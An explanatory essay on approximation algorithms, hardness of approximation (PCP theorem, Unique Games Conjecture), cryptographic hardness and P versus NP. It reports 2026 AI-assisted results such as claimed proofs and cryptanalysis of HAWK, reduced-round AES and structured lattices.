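Suppose a van can carry a limited weight, and the firm wants to load the most valuable selection from 100 parcels. This is the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard. One exact method builds a table of the lightest selection of parcels for each possible total value. If the values have many digits, the table may need exponentially many entries.

Suppose every parcel fits in the van on its own and the most valuable is worth $10,000. The algorithm gets rid of the extra digits by rounding each value down to a whole dollar, then solves the rounded problem exactly. This loses less than $1 per parcel, or less than $100 across all 100 parcels. The best load is worth at least $10,000, since the van could carry just the most valuable parcel, so the loss is less than 1%. The table now has at most a million entries, and filling it takes about 100 million steps. Rounding to ten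 cents instead keeps the loss below 0.1% but takes ten times as long.

Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed independently in 1996 that the shortest route can also be approximated to any chosen precision when distances are measured in straight lines on a plane. Arora's algorithm divides the map into smaller and smaller squares and lets the route cross each boundary only at a few fixed points. If the grid's position is random, detours to these points add only a small percentage to the route's length on average, and the algorithm can find the best route that obeys this restriction square by square. A smaller error requires more crossing points, and the running time rises much faster than it does for knapsack.

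### Guarantees that stop short

Driving distances aren't straight lines, but going through a third stop is never shorter than taking the shortest way direct. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides used this rule to guarantee a tour at most 3/2 times as long as the best one:

1. Connect all the stops with the shortest possible network of roads. This network is no longer than the best tour, because a tour with one leg removed also connects every stop.
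2. Find the stops where an odd number of roads meet, and join them in pairs as cheaply as possible. A tour of only these stops is no longer than the best full tour. Its alternate legs give two ways of pairing them, so the cheaper way adds at most half the length of the best tour.
3. An even number of roads now meet at every stop, so the courier can drive each road once and return to the start. Skipping stops already visited doesn't make the drive longer.

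The ratio stayed at 3/2 until 2020, when Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered it by about 10⁻³⁶. Theorists have also proved that guaranteeing a tour within about 0.8% of the best is NP-hard. Nobody knows where the limit lies between 0.8% and 50%.

*Max-Cut* is the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups to separate as many linked pairs as possible. Flipping a coin for each point separates half the linked pairs on average, which is at least half the maximum. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson raised that guarantee to 0.878 of the maximum.

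Their algorithm first gives each point an arrow of length 1 instead of a group. The arrows can point in any direction, in as many dimensions as there are points. Each link scores (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between its two arrows, so opposite arrows score 1 and identical arrows score 0. A real division is the special case where all the arrows lie along one line, so the best total score for arrows is at least as high as the score of the best division. *Semidefinite programming*, a relative of linear programming, finds the best arrows in polynomial time. For three points that are all linked, the best arrows are 120° apart and each link scores 3/4, for a total of 2.25.

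The algorithm then slices through the centre at a random angle and groups the points by which side their arrows fall on. The slice separates two arrows at an angle θ to each other with probability θ/180°. For the three points, this probability is 2/3 per pair, so the slice separates two pairs on average, which is the best possible. The probability of separating a linked pair is always at least 0.878 times the link's score. The ratio is lowest at about 134°, where the probability is 0.744 and the score is 0.847.

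For some problems, the guarantee gets worse as the instance grows. Suppose the firm wants every district to be within half an hour's drive of a depot, using as few depots as possible. This is an example of *set cover*. A greedy algorithm repeatedly chooses the depot that reaches the most uncovered districts. If the best plan uses k depots, one of them must reach at least 1/k of the uncovered districts, so each greedy choice covers at least that share. After about k ln n choices, all n districts are covered. For a million districts, the greedy plan may need up to 14 times as many depots as the best one. In 2014 Irit Dinur and David Steurer proved that guaranteeing a noticeably better ratio than ln n is NP-hard.

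Even a rough approximation to the largest clique in a network of n points is hard to guarantee. Choosing any single point gives a clique within a factor of n of the largest, but David Zuckerman, building on work by Johan Håstad, proved in 2006 that guaranteeing a factor of n^0.99, or n to any other fixed power below 1, is NP-hard.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a milder result of this type for the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular many-dimensional grid nearest to a given location. According to the announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, approximating the answer is hard even to within a factor that grows polynomially.

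### How to prove that rough answers are hard

Such a proof needs a large gap between the best answer when a solution to the original problem exists and the best answer when none does. The translation that makes the courier's problem NP-hard leaves only a small gap. It gives roads length 1 and missing roads length 2, so the best tour has length n + 1 if a round trip exists and at least n + 2 if not. For 1,000 addresses these differ by only 0.1%, so an algorithm that guarantees a tour within 1% of the best can't distinguish the two cases. Without the rule about detours, the missing roads could be a million times longer, and even a very rough answer would show whether a round trip exists.

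3-SAT has the same difficulty, because the best setting for an unsolvable formula may break only one rule in a million. A hardness proof needs a translation that keeps solvable formulas solvable but turns unsolvable ones into formulas where every setting breaks at least a fixed share of the rules. The *PCP theorem* of 1992 provides such a translation.

The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem shows that anyone can rewrite a proof of a "yes" answer to an NP problem so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. A correct proof always passes, but if the answer is "no", any supposed proof fails at least half the time. Each possible random choice gives a rule about a few bits, and there are only polynomially many choices. Listing all these rules gives a problem in which either every rule can be satisfied or at most half can.

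Dinur found a simpler proof of the theorem in 2005. It starts with a network in which each point holds one of a few values and each link has a rule about the values at its ends. If the original formula is unsolvable, every choice of values breaks at least one rule, but perhaps only one. The proof then repeats these steps:

1. Add links so that no part of the network is poorly connected to the rest.
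2. Make each point record a value for every point within a few steps of it, as well as its own. Replace the links with short walks. A walk fails if the records at its two ends disagree or break a rule along the way. One broken link spoils many walks, so the share of failures rises.
3. The records use far more values than the original points did, so encode them in a way that returns to a few values per point. This gives up part of the gain.

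Each round at least doubles the share of broken rules until it reaches a fixed level, and enlarges the network by a constant factor. If one rule in a million is broken at the start, fewer than 20 rounds are enough to reach that level. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the formula's size, so the whole translation stays polynomial.

The gap carries over to cliques. In the translation from 3-SAT to independent set, the largest set has one point for each rule that the best setting satisfies. Swapping links and non-links turns this set into a clique. Theorists can then widen the gap by building a new network from pairs of points, where two pairs are linked if their first points are linked or identical and so are their second points. If the largest clique had k points, the new one has k², so repeating the step turns a factor of 2 into 4, then 16.

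### The 7/8 limit for 3-SAT

In a formula of 8,000 rules, where each rule involves exactly three different switches, only one of the eight settings of those three switches breaks a given rule. Setting every switch by coin flip therefore satisfies 7,000 rules on average. An algorithm can guarantee at least that many without coin flips. It goes through the switches one at a time, calculates how many rules would be satisfied on average with the switch on and with it off if the remaining switches were set at random, and picks the better option. The average never falls, so the final setting satisfies at least 7,000 rules.

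In 1997 Håstad proved that for large formulas, it is NP-hard to guarantee satisfying any fixed share of the rules above 7/8, even if some setting satisfies them all. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm does noticeably better than flipping coins in the worst case. The apparent failure of ETH doesn't affect this result.

Most of the work was on a related problem about equations, each of which states whether an odd or an even number of its three switches are on. Setting the switches by coin flips satisfies half the equations on average. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) summarises Håstad's result that it is NP-hard to tell whether some setting satisfies almost all the equations or no setting satisfies noticeably more than half.

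An equation forbids four of the eight settings of its three switches. A 3-SAT rule can forbid one setting, so each equation becomes four rules, and a thousand equations become 4,000. A setting that satisfies an equation satisfies all four of its rules, while a setting that breaks the equation satisfies three. If almost all the equations can hold at once, so can almost all the rules. If only about 500 can, the best setting satisfies about 500 × 4 + 500 × 3 = 3,500 rules, or 7/8 of them. Håstad needed a more difficult argument for formulas in which every rule can be satisfied.

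### Gadgets found by an AI system

The four rules that replace an equation form a *gadget*, a small piece of one problem that imitates a rule of another. A good gadget preserves as much of the gap as possible. In the 1990s Luca Trevisan and colleagues used linear programming to find gadgets that turn Håstad's equations into Max-Cut problems. As a result, we know that guaranteeing more than 16/17 (about 0.941) of the best cut is NP-hard.

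In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) searched for gadgets for versions of Max-Cut with three and four groups. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. One gadget for three groups has 12 variables, six of which are there only to make the translation work. Testing a gadget can take exponential time, so AlphaEvolve also rewrote the testing program, in some cases making it 10,000 times faster.

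For four groups, the new gadgets show that guaranteeing more than 0.987 of the best division is NP-hard, which lowers the previous limit of 0.9883. The best known algorithm guarantees only about 0.857, so most of the gap between the algorithm and the limit remains. For three groups, the new gadgets give a limit of 0.9649. This is better than earlier gadgets gave, but weaker than the limit of 16/17 (about 0.941) that researchers had already proved another way.

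### The Unique Games Conjecture

Neither people nor AI systems have closed the gap for Max-Cut between 0.878 and 0.941 using gadgets. Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture in 2002 that would settle it if true. He was trying to understand graph colouring, in which linked points must get different colours. According to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), he suspected that colouring a graph stays hard even with many more colours than it needs.

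In a *unique game*, each link has a rule that pairs off the colours, so the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. Max-Cut is a unique game with two colours, in which every rule requires the two ends to differ. If all the rules are compatible, the game can be solved easily by trying each colour at one point and following the rules from there. A few incompatible rules can make this method fail. The *Unique Games Conjecture* is that for any small ε, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some colouring satisfies a share 1 − ε of the rules from games in which no colouring satisfies more than a share ε.

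If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing more than 0.878 for Max-Cut is NP-hard. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that semidefinite programming would then give the best possible ratio for a large class of problems. The conjecture would also settle how closely we can approximate *vertex cover*, which asks for the fewest points that touch every link. Repeatedly taking both ends of an uncovered link until every link is covered uses at most twice the minimum number of points, because any solution needs at least one end of each chosen link.

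| Problem | Best guarantee | Proved NP-hard to beat | Limit if the conjecture is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | 0.941 | 0.878 |
| Vertex cover | 2 | 1.414 | 2 |
| Metric tours | just under 1.5 | about 1.008 | no better limit known |

Researchers used to disagree about whether the conjecture was true. A subexponential algorithm for unique games was evidence against it, though such an algorithm doesn't contradict NP-hardness. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer, Muli Safra and others completed a proof that it is NP-hard to distinguish games where half the rules can be satisfied from games where almost none can. Boaz Barak, who had been a prominent doubter, called this "very strong evidence" for the conjecture.

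In October 2026 Fei and colleagues proved a related conjecture of Khot's, in which a colour at one end of a link allows four colours at the other. It follows that colouring every network that needs only three colours is NP-hard even when a thousand colours, or any other fixed number, can be used. The previous proof covered at most five colours.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, among 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes 475 files of Lean code that cover the conjecture's full statement and prove the PCP theorem and Håstad's result on equations from scratch. Xie didn't compile the code, and OpenAI's catalogue listed the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked".

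thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that Aaronson called the result a proof. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards one for many years. But people still need to check that Lean code matches the claim. For OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the code didn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks it does solve the problem (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). Fei and colleagues still treat the Unique Games Conjecture as open, and *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) still assumes it.

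If the proof is correct, the limits in the table's last column will depend only on P ≠ NP. But we could still infer little from them about problems of practical size. Xie notes that the exponent in the reduction's running time is "tower-like", meaning it grows like 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on as the required precision increases. At high precision, the reduction could turn even a tiny formula into a game too large to write down.

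### When the last per cent matters

Anyone with a laptop can already get the 0.878 guarantee for Max-Cut. If the Unique Games Conjecture and P ≠ NP are both true, a superintelligence couldn't guarantee more in polynomial time, but it could still do better on the instances it meets. In Goemans and Williamson's experiments, their algorithm usually came within about 4% of the best cut. The arrows' total score also shows how far, at most, an answer is from the best. If the score is 2,250 and a program has found a division that separates 2,200 links, that division is within about 2.2% of the best.

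For some problems, existing answers are already close to the best possible. Helsgaun's tour of 1.9 million places is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible tour, so no intelligence could shorten it by more than that. A superintelligence could improve more on answers that are still far from the best.

Small differences matter more when profit margins are thin, as they are in delivery, or when firms compete directly. If two firms bid for a contract and the lower bid wins, a tiny saving can decide who gets it.

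How close an answer is to the best also depends on what is being counted. The points outside a vertex cover have no links between them, so they form an independent set. Suppose the smallest cover of a 1,000-point network has 500 points. An algorithm with a ratio of 2 may return all 1,000 points and still meet its guarantee for the cover. The independent set left over is then empty, although the largest possible one has 500 points.

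In safety work, it matters whether an approximate answer costs more than the best one or misses a requirement. A bridge that uses 5% more steel than necessary can still carry every required load, but one that uses the least steel and withstands only 99% of the required loads may collapse. Engineers can often accept a higher cost to keep the safety margin, as long as they can find a design that meets every requirement.

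Some goals have no useful near-best answer. For example, a chip designer may use a SAT solver to look for an input that makes a circuit fail, giving it rules that describe the circuit and the failure. A set of values that satisfies 99.9% of those rules usually breaks a rule about how the circuit works, so it doesn't reveal a fault in the real circuit.

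## Cryptography: problems built to be hard

Cryptography is where a superintelligence is most likely to meet a problem it can't solve. Route-planning software can often exploit structure in the addresses a courier has to serve, but experts design encryption to give an attacker as little usable structure as possible. The key is random, so the attacker faces a typical instance of the problem rather than a rare worst case, and the defender chooses how long the key is.

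An almost correct key is also useless. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for data whose sender and receiver share a key, uses keys of at least 128 bits. Changing one bit of the key completely scrambles the decrypted message, so a key with 127 correct bits yields the same kind of gibberish as a random guess. If an attacker could tell whether each bit was right, about 128 trials would reveal the whole key. Methods that improve an answer by small changes work well on delivery routes, but here nothing shows whether a change helped.

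### Easy to compute, hard to reverse

Modern cryptography depends on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute such a function f. But given only f(x) for a random n-bit string x, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a tiny chance of finding an input that produces that output. As n grows, this chance eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every fixed power.

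Multiplying two large primes is easy but probably hard to reverse. Anyone can multiply 7,919 by 6,841 on paper to get 54,173,879, but recovering the two primes by trial division takes hundreds of attempts. A computer can multiply primes of about 300 digits almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an attacker could invert any easily computed function one bit at a time. The attacker would first ask, "Is there an input that starts with 0 and gives this output?" This is an NP question, since such an input would prove a "yes". The answer determines the first bit, and n such questions reveal a whole n-bit input. But proving P ≠ NP wouldn't prove that one-way functions exist, because P ≠ NP guarantees only that some instances are hard.

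The *one-time pad*, an old method, needs no such assumption. Its key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. For every possible message of that length, some key turns it into the text that the attacker sees, so the text reveals nothing about the message except its length. No amount of intelligence or computing power can extract more from it. But the two sides must first exchange as much secret key as they will ever send in messages, which is impractical for most uses.

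### What AES, RSA and lattice schemes rest on

AES encrypts 128-bit blocks in rounds, ten of them when the key is 128 bits long. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, mixes the bytes and combines the result with bits derived from the key. No well-known mathematical problem underlies the cipher, and its security depends on nobody having found a pattern that survives all the rounds. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in Cryptography Engineering (2026) that designers of such ciphers look for structures that are quick to apply but hard to untangle.

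Public-key schemes, which let people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, need more mathematical structure. In a toy version of RSA, the owner multiplies the primes 5 and 11 and publishes 55. To send the number 7, someone cubes it to get 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. The owner raises 13 to the power 27, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 7. The secret number 27 works because 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Anyone who can factor 55 can find the secret number. Real RSA keys are usually at least 2,048 bits long.

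A large quantum computer could factor such numbers with Shor's algorithm, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen replacements. The main ones are lattice schemes, which hide a secret in equations with small errors. Suppose the secret numbers are a = 3 and b = 2, and the published equations are 2a + 3b = 12 and 5a + 7b = 29. Anyone can find the secret by elimination, but if an error changes 29 to 30, elimination gives a = 6 and b = 0. Real schemes have hundreds of unknowns and keep only remainders, so the errors make elimination useless. Finding the secret amounts to finding a nearby point in a *lattice*, a regular grid in hundreds of dimensions.

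In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that an efficient method for solving random instances of a certain lattice problem could also be used to find approximate solutions to related problems on every lattice. Few other kinds of cryptography have such a link between typical and worst cases. But finding such rough approximations is almost certainly not NP-hard, so lattice schemes could be breakable even if P ≠ NP.

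### How long it takes to try every key

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The table shows how long it would take to try every key of a given length. On average, an attacker would find the right one halfway through.

| Key length | At 10¹⁸ trials per second | At 10²⁴ trials per second |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.07 seconds | under a microsecond |
| 80 bits | 14 days | 1.2 seconds |
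| 128 bits | about 10¹³ years | about 10⁷ years |
| 256 bits | about 4 × 10⁵¹ years | about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years |

The 56-bit row describes DES, the American standard that was replaced by AES and is now easy to break. A defender can cancel a million-fold gain in an attacker's computing speed by adding 20 bits to the key. AES uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so the longer key takes the defender about 40% more work but multiplies the number of keys to try by 2¹²⁸.

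Energy limits the search too. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing one bit for each possible 256-bit key would take more energy than a trillion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes. Computers that never erase anything could avoid this limit in principle, but they would still need the time to try the keys.

These figures apply only if the attacker has nothing better than trying every key. Attackers can do better against RSA, because the best factoring method for ordinary computers takes subexponential time. In 2020, researchers used it to factor an 829-bit number of the kind used in RSA. Users compensate by choosing larger numbers. NIST rates a 3,072-bit RSA key as roughly as strong as a 128-bit AES key.

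### Schemes that fell and a claim that failed

Since nobody can prove these schemes secure, cryptographers trust the ones that experts have tried hard to break and couldn't. That evidence can mislead. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow, a signature scheme and finalist in NIST's competition for new cryptographic schemes, at its lowest security level in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate, using a theorem from 1997. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the attack on SIKE took an hour on a laptop. Both schemes had been public for years, and neither break depended on faster computers.

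In April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that seemed to solve, in polynomial time, some of the problems that lattice schemes rely on for security. About a week later, two readers independently found an error that he couldn't fix, and he acknowledged that the main claim no longer held.

Trust in a scheme should therefore depend on how much skilled effort has gone into attacking it. AES has been a standard since 2001, and Green says the US National Security Agency (NSA) has also tested it extensively in secret. He is less sure about public-key schemes, which rest on a handful of mathematical problems. He thinks too few people have studied even the older schemes, such as RSA, to rule out better attacks. AI systems can now supply much more of the skilled effort needed to search for attacks.

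### What AI systems achieved in 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had developed with little human help. Each cost about $100,000 in computing. The first was on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had passed two rounds of expert review for NIST. A researcher who wasn't a lattice expert supervised the model, which needed about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack.

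For a small test version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. Anyone can confirm this by running the code. The attack still takes exponential time and is impractical against the versions meant for real use. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its claimed security, which made it much less appealing. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that its designers withdrew it.

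According to Green, the attack used known tools more thoroughly than people had managed to, and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. That thoroughness still gives machines an advantage, because many schemes have had much less scrutiny than HAWK.

The second attack is on a simplified AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but it needs the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. At 10¹⁸ messages a second, that would take 1.3 million years. The attacker's own 2⁸⁹ operations would take another 20 years at the same rate. The attack doesn't work on the full 10-round AES, for which a well-known attack from 2011 is only about four times faster than trying every key.

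Anthropic also described early results on less-studied ciphers. The best earlier attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2⁸⁶ steps. Mythos Preview found one that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. This shows how quickly an attack can go from impractical to easy, though the full cipher remains unbroken.

Researchers from ETH Zurich, Anthropic and several other institutions have also built CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), five AI models each broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in the benchmark's easier tier and six to twelve full-strength schemes in the harder one. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) called the results early but "definitely something to watch".

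In November Anthropic announced a quantum attack on *structured* lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys smaller but give attackers more to exploit. NIST's standards for key exchange (ML-KEM) and signatures (ML-DSA) both use structured lattices. The attack's running time grows roughly as n to the power log n, much more slowly than an exponential. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would still need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break the weakest versions of the two standards.

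Hidden factors account for most of the computation the attack needs. The standards fix n at 256, and 256 to the power log₂ 256 is only 2⁶⁴. The panel expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether any will make it need less computation than older attacks on the standards. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

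Lean has checked the proofs, but no independent mathematician had done so by 1 December, when Martin (2026) reported on them in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. Only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. Two days later, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. According to Martin, about 70% of browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare already uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method, in which case an attacker would have to break both.

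The public may not have seen the strongest results. On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies didn't name the systems, so outsiders can't judge how serious the discoveries are.

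### Why a faster 3-SAT algorithm need not break a cipher

An attacker who has a message and its encrypted form can write the search for the key as a 3-SAT formula. The October 2026 algorithms that appear to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis would work on this formula too, but for AES with a 128-bit key, the formula has far more than 128 variables because it must also represent the cipher's intermediate results. AES looks up its substitution table 200 times, and each lookup takes roughly a hundred logic gates. One variable per gate makes about 20,000 variables, even without the mixing steps.

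For 20,000 variables, a method that takes 1.307ⁿ steps needs about 2⁷⁷⁰⁰ steps, while trying every key takes only 2¹²⁸. The new algorithms' bound for formulas with few rules per variable gives about 2⁵³⁰⁰ steps, even if the hidden constant is generously assumed to be 1. An algorithm that took 2 to the power √n steps would need about 2¹⁴¹, which is still slower than trying every key. One that took 2 to the power n^0.4 steps would need only about 2⁵³, which a machine running 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in a fraction of a second.

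Encryption was one of the first things Ryan Williams asked OpenAI about. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, the company had checked and was reasonably sure that its result broke nothing. CIRG reports that others have since used the result to attack structured lattices in slightly subexponential time on ordinary computers, but it reports no practical break.

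Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, told AFP that the result is no security threat now but that later extensions might require stronger encryption. In the French version of the interview, he also says that follow-up work could make data protected years ago readable. Longer keys or a new cipher can protect future messages, but not copies that someone has already made. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A secret that must last thirty years therefore needs a cipher that can resist attacks developed during that time.

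### A secure cipher in an insecure system

Most attackers don't try to break the cipher. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) cites IBM as saying that human error causes most data breaches. Someone may enter a password on a fake login page, for example, or leave a database open to the internet. Strong encryption doesn't help if an intruder logs in as an authorised user, because the system then decrypts the data for them.

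Gwern cites Edward Snowden's leaks, which revealed that the NSA intercepted computers in the post to add hidden hardware, tapped private cables between data centres and obtained keys through legal orders or theft. None of this required factoring large numbers faster than anyone else. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of factoring, or whether one-way functions exist at all, is often among the least important considerations in a system's security.

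AI systems are already good at finding software flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data. Programmers had implemented sound algorithms incorrectly. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair such mistakes, but they also have to get the repairs onto every affected device.

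If someone encrypts a file with a random 256-bit AES key and then destroys every copy of the key and the unencrypted file, even a superintelligence could probably never read it. But people usually encrypt data they want to open again later, so the key has to exist somewhere. Stealing it from a phone, or persuading its owner to hand it over, may be much easier than breaking AES.

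## What each answer to P versus NP would change

If an attacker could solve every NP problem quickly, no key length would make AES secure. The same method would find a courier's shortest route. The P versus NP question is whether a polynomial-time method exists for every NP problem, but the answer alone would not settle how hard these problems are in practice. A polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow to use, and a problem outside P can still be easy in nearly every instance people encounter.

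### If P = NP and the algorithm is fast

Suppose somebody found an algorithm that solves n-variable 3-SAT formulas in n² steps. The problem of finding a 128-bit AES key can be written as a formula with roughly 20,000 variables, so the algorithm would need about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in about a second. Doubling the number of variables would only quadruple the work. The algorithm could break public-key schemes in the same way, and one-time pads would be almost the only secure encryption left.

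The algorithm would also be powerful for learning from data. Whether any circuit of at most 1,000 gates matches every measurement in a dataset is an NP question, and a small circuit that matches a great many measurements usually predicts new ones from the same source well.

If P = NP, some questions that probably lie outside NP would become easy too. For example, an engineer might ask whether there is a bridge design within a budget that survives every combination of loads. A design alone doesn't prove that the answer is yes, because someone would still have to check all the combinations. But if P = NP, an algorithm can quickly search for a combination that breaks a given design. Designs are then quick to check, so the engineer's question becomes an NP question. With an n² algorithm, each extra layer of "there is" or "for every" in a question squares the running time, so for n = 1,000 a million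 steps become 10¹² and then 10²⁴. A game of n moves has n layers, and P = NP isn't known to make such games easy. Chess on an n-by-n board would stay hard, because the time hierarchy theorem implies that it is outside P whether or not P = NP.

In March 1956, fifteen years before Cook's paper, the logician Kurt Gödel described what such an algorithm would mean for mathematics in a letter to John von Neumann. He imagined a machine that decides whether a statement has a formal proof of at most N symbols. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so this is an NP question if N counts as the input size. Gödel asked how fast the machine's running time must grow with N. If it grew only like N or N², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. They could choose N so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further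 about the problem.

AI systems now find long proofs without any such algorithm. According to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, that has about 17.4 million lines of Lean code. If that is around a billion symbols, a method taking N² steps could find a proof of that length in about 10¹⁸ steps. Unlike today's systems, Gödel's machine could also establish that no proof of a given length exists. When an AI system fails to find a proof, one may still exist.

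### If the algorithm is slow or nobody can write it down

An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but a machine limited to 10¹⁸ steps might not finish running it on a formula with two variables. A large enough constant factor would also make an algorithm impractical. Researchers have often improved on the first polynomial-time algorithm for a problem, as when they cut the exponent for the primality test from Kanpur from about 12 to about 6. A superintelligence might improve a bad algorithm much further than people could, but a better one may not exist.

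A proof that P = NP might also show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying it. Theorems by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour imply that some algorithm can decide in about n³ steps whether a network with n nodes fits in three-dimensional space without any loop forming a knot. The algorithm only has to check for a finite list of forbidden patterns, but nobody knows the full list. Donald Knuth has said he suspects that P = NP and that a proof would be unhelpful because it would not provide the algorithm.

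In that case there would still be one algorithm to run, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. *Levin's universal search* works through all possible programs at once:

1. It gives each program a share of the running time. A program of L bits gets about 1/2ᴸ of the total.
2. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it against the formula.
3. It stops at the first answer that satisfies every rule.

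If some program of L bits finds solutions in t steps, Levin's search finds them in roughly 2ᴸ × t steps, plus the time for checking. L doesn't depend on the formula, so 2ᴸ is a constant, and no other algorithm for finding solutions can be faster by more than a constant factor. If P = NP, the search therefore already finds solutions in polynomial time wherever they exist. (On a formula with no solution, it never stops.)

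The search's constant factor makes it impractical. Finding a program of just 1,000 bits (125 characters) would slow the search by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. For any formula with fewer than 1,000 variables, trying every setting would be quicker.

Levin's search is this slow because it has no way to judge which programs are promising. A superintelligence could use its own judgement to divide the time among programs. If it gave the right program a thousandth of the time, the search would take about a thousand times as long as running that program alone. But the superintelligence would first have to think of that program, or of a short list that included it.

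### If P ≠ NP, or the axioms cannot decide

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that is correct on every instance of an NP-complete problem, but not necessarily much more. An algorithm that takes n to the power log log log n steps, with logarithms to base 2, isn't polynomial, because the exponent grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that it is only about 2.1 when n is a million and about 3 when n is 10⁸⁰. A superintelligence with such an algorithm for an NP-complete problem could do nearly everything that P = NP is supposed to allow.

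Most researchers already assume that P ≠ NP, so they might learn more from how it is proved than from the result itself. A strong enough method could give limits for specific input sizes, like the one Stockmeyer and Meyer proved for logical sentences of 610 symbols.

The usual axioms of mathematics might also fail to settle the question. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent axiom system of the usual kind, if strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some statements undecided. Some of these statements are about computers. The *Busy Beaver* number BB(k) is the most steps that a simple machine with k internal states can take before stopping. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that he and Adam Yedidia showed in 2016 that the axioms of set theory can't determine BB(8000), and that by October 2026 Elliot Glazer had lowered this to BB(230). These results use machines that people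 designed so that the axioms can't settle whether they stop, and there is no sign that P versus NP is similar.

Even if P versus NP were independent of the standard axioms, meaning they could neither prove nor disprove that P = NP, a fast algorithm for NP problems would either exist or not. A superintelligence that had one could use it without a proof that it always works, because it could check each solution it found. Independence might even help a superintelligence. Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi showed in the early 1990s that if logicians could prove P ≠ NP independent of the standard axioms of arithmetic using known methods, NP problems would have nearly polynomial algorithms, at least over some enormous ranges of input size.

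### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists know. He illustrated them with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss as a schoolboy. Gauss's teacher wants to embarrass him in front of the class with a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer the teacher can show. The story also works with a superintelligence in place of Gauss.

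| World | Some NP instances are hard | Typical instances can be hard | One-way functions exist | Public-key encryption is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | no | no | no | no |
| Heuristica | yes | no | no | no |
| Pessiland | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minicrypt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | yes | yes | yes | yes |

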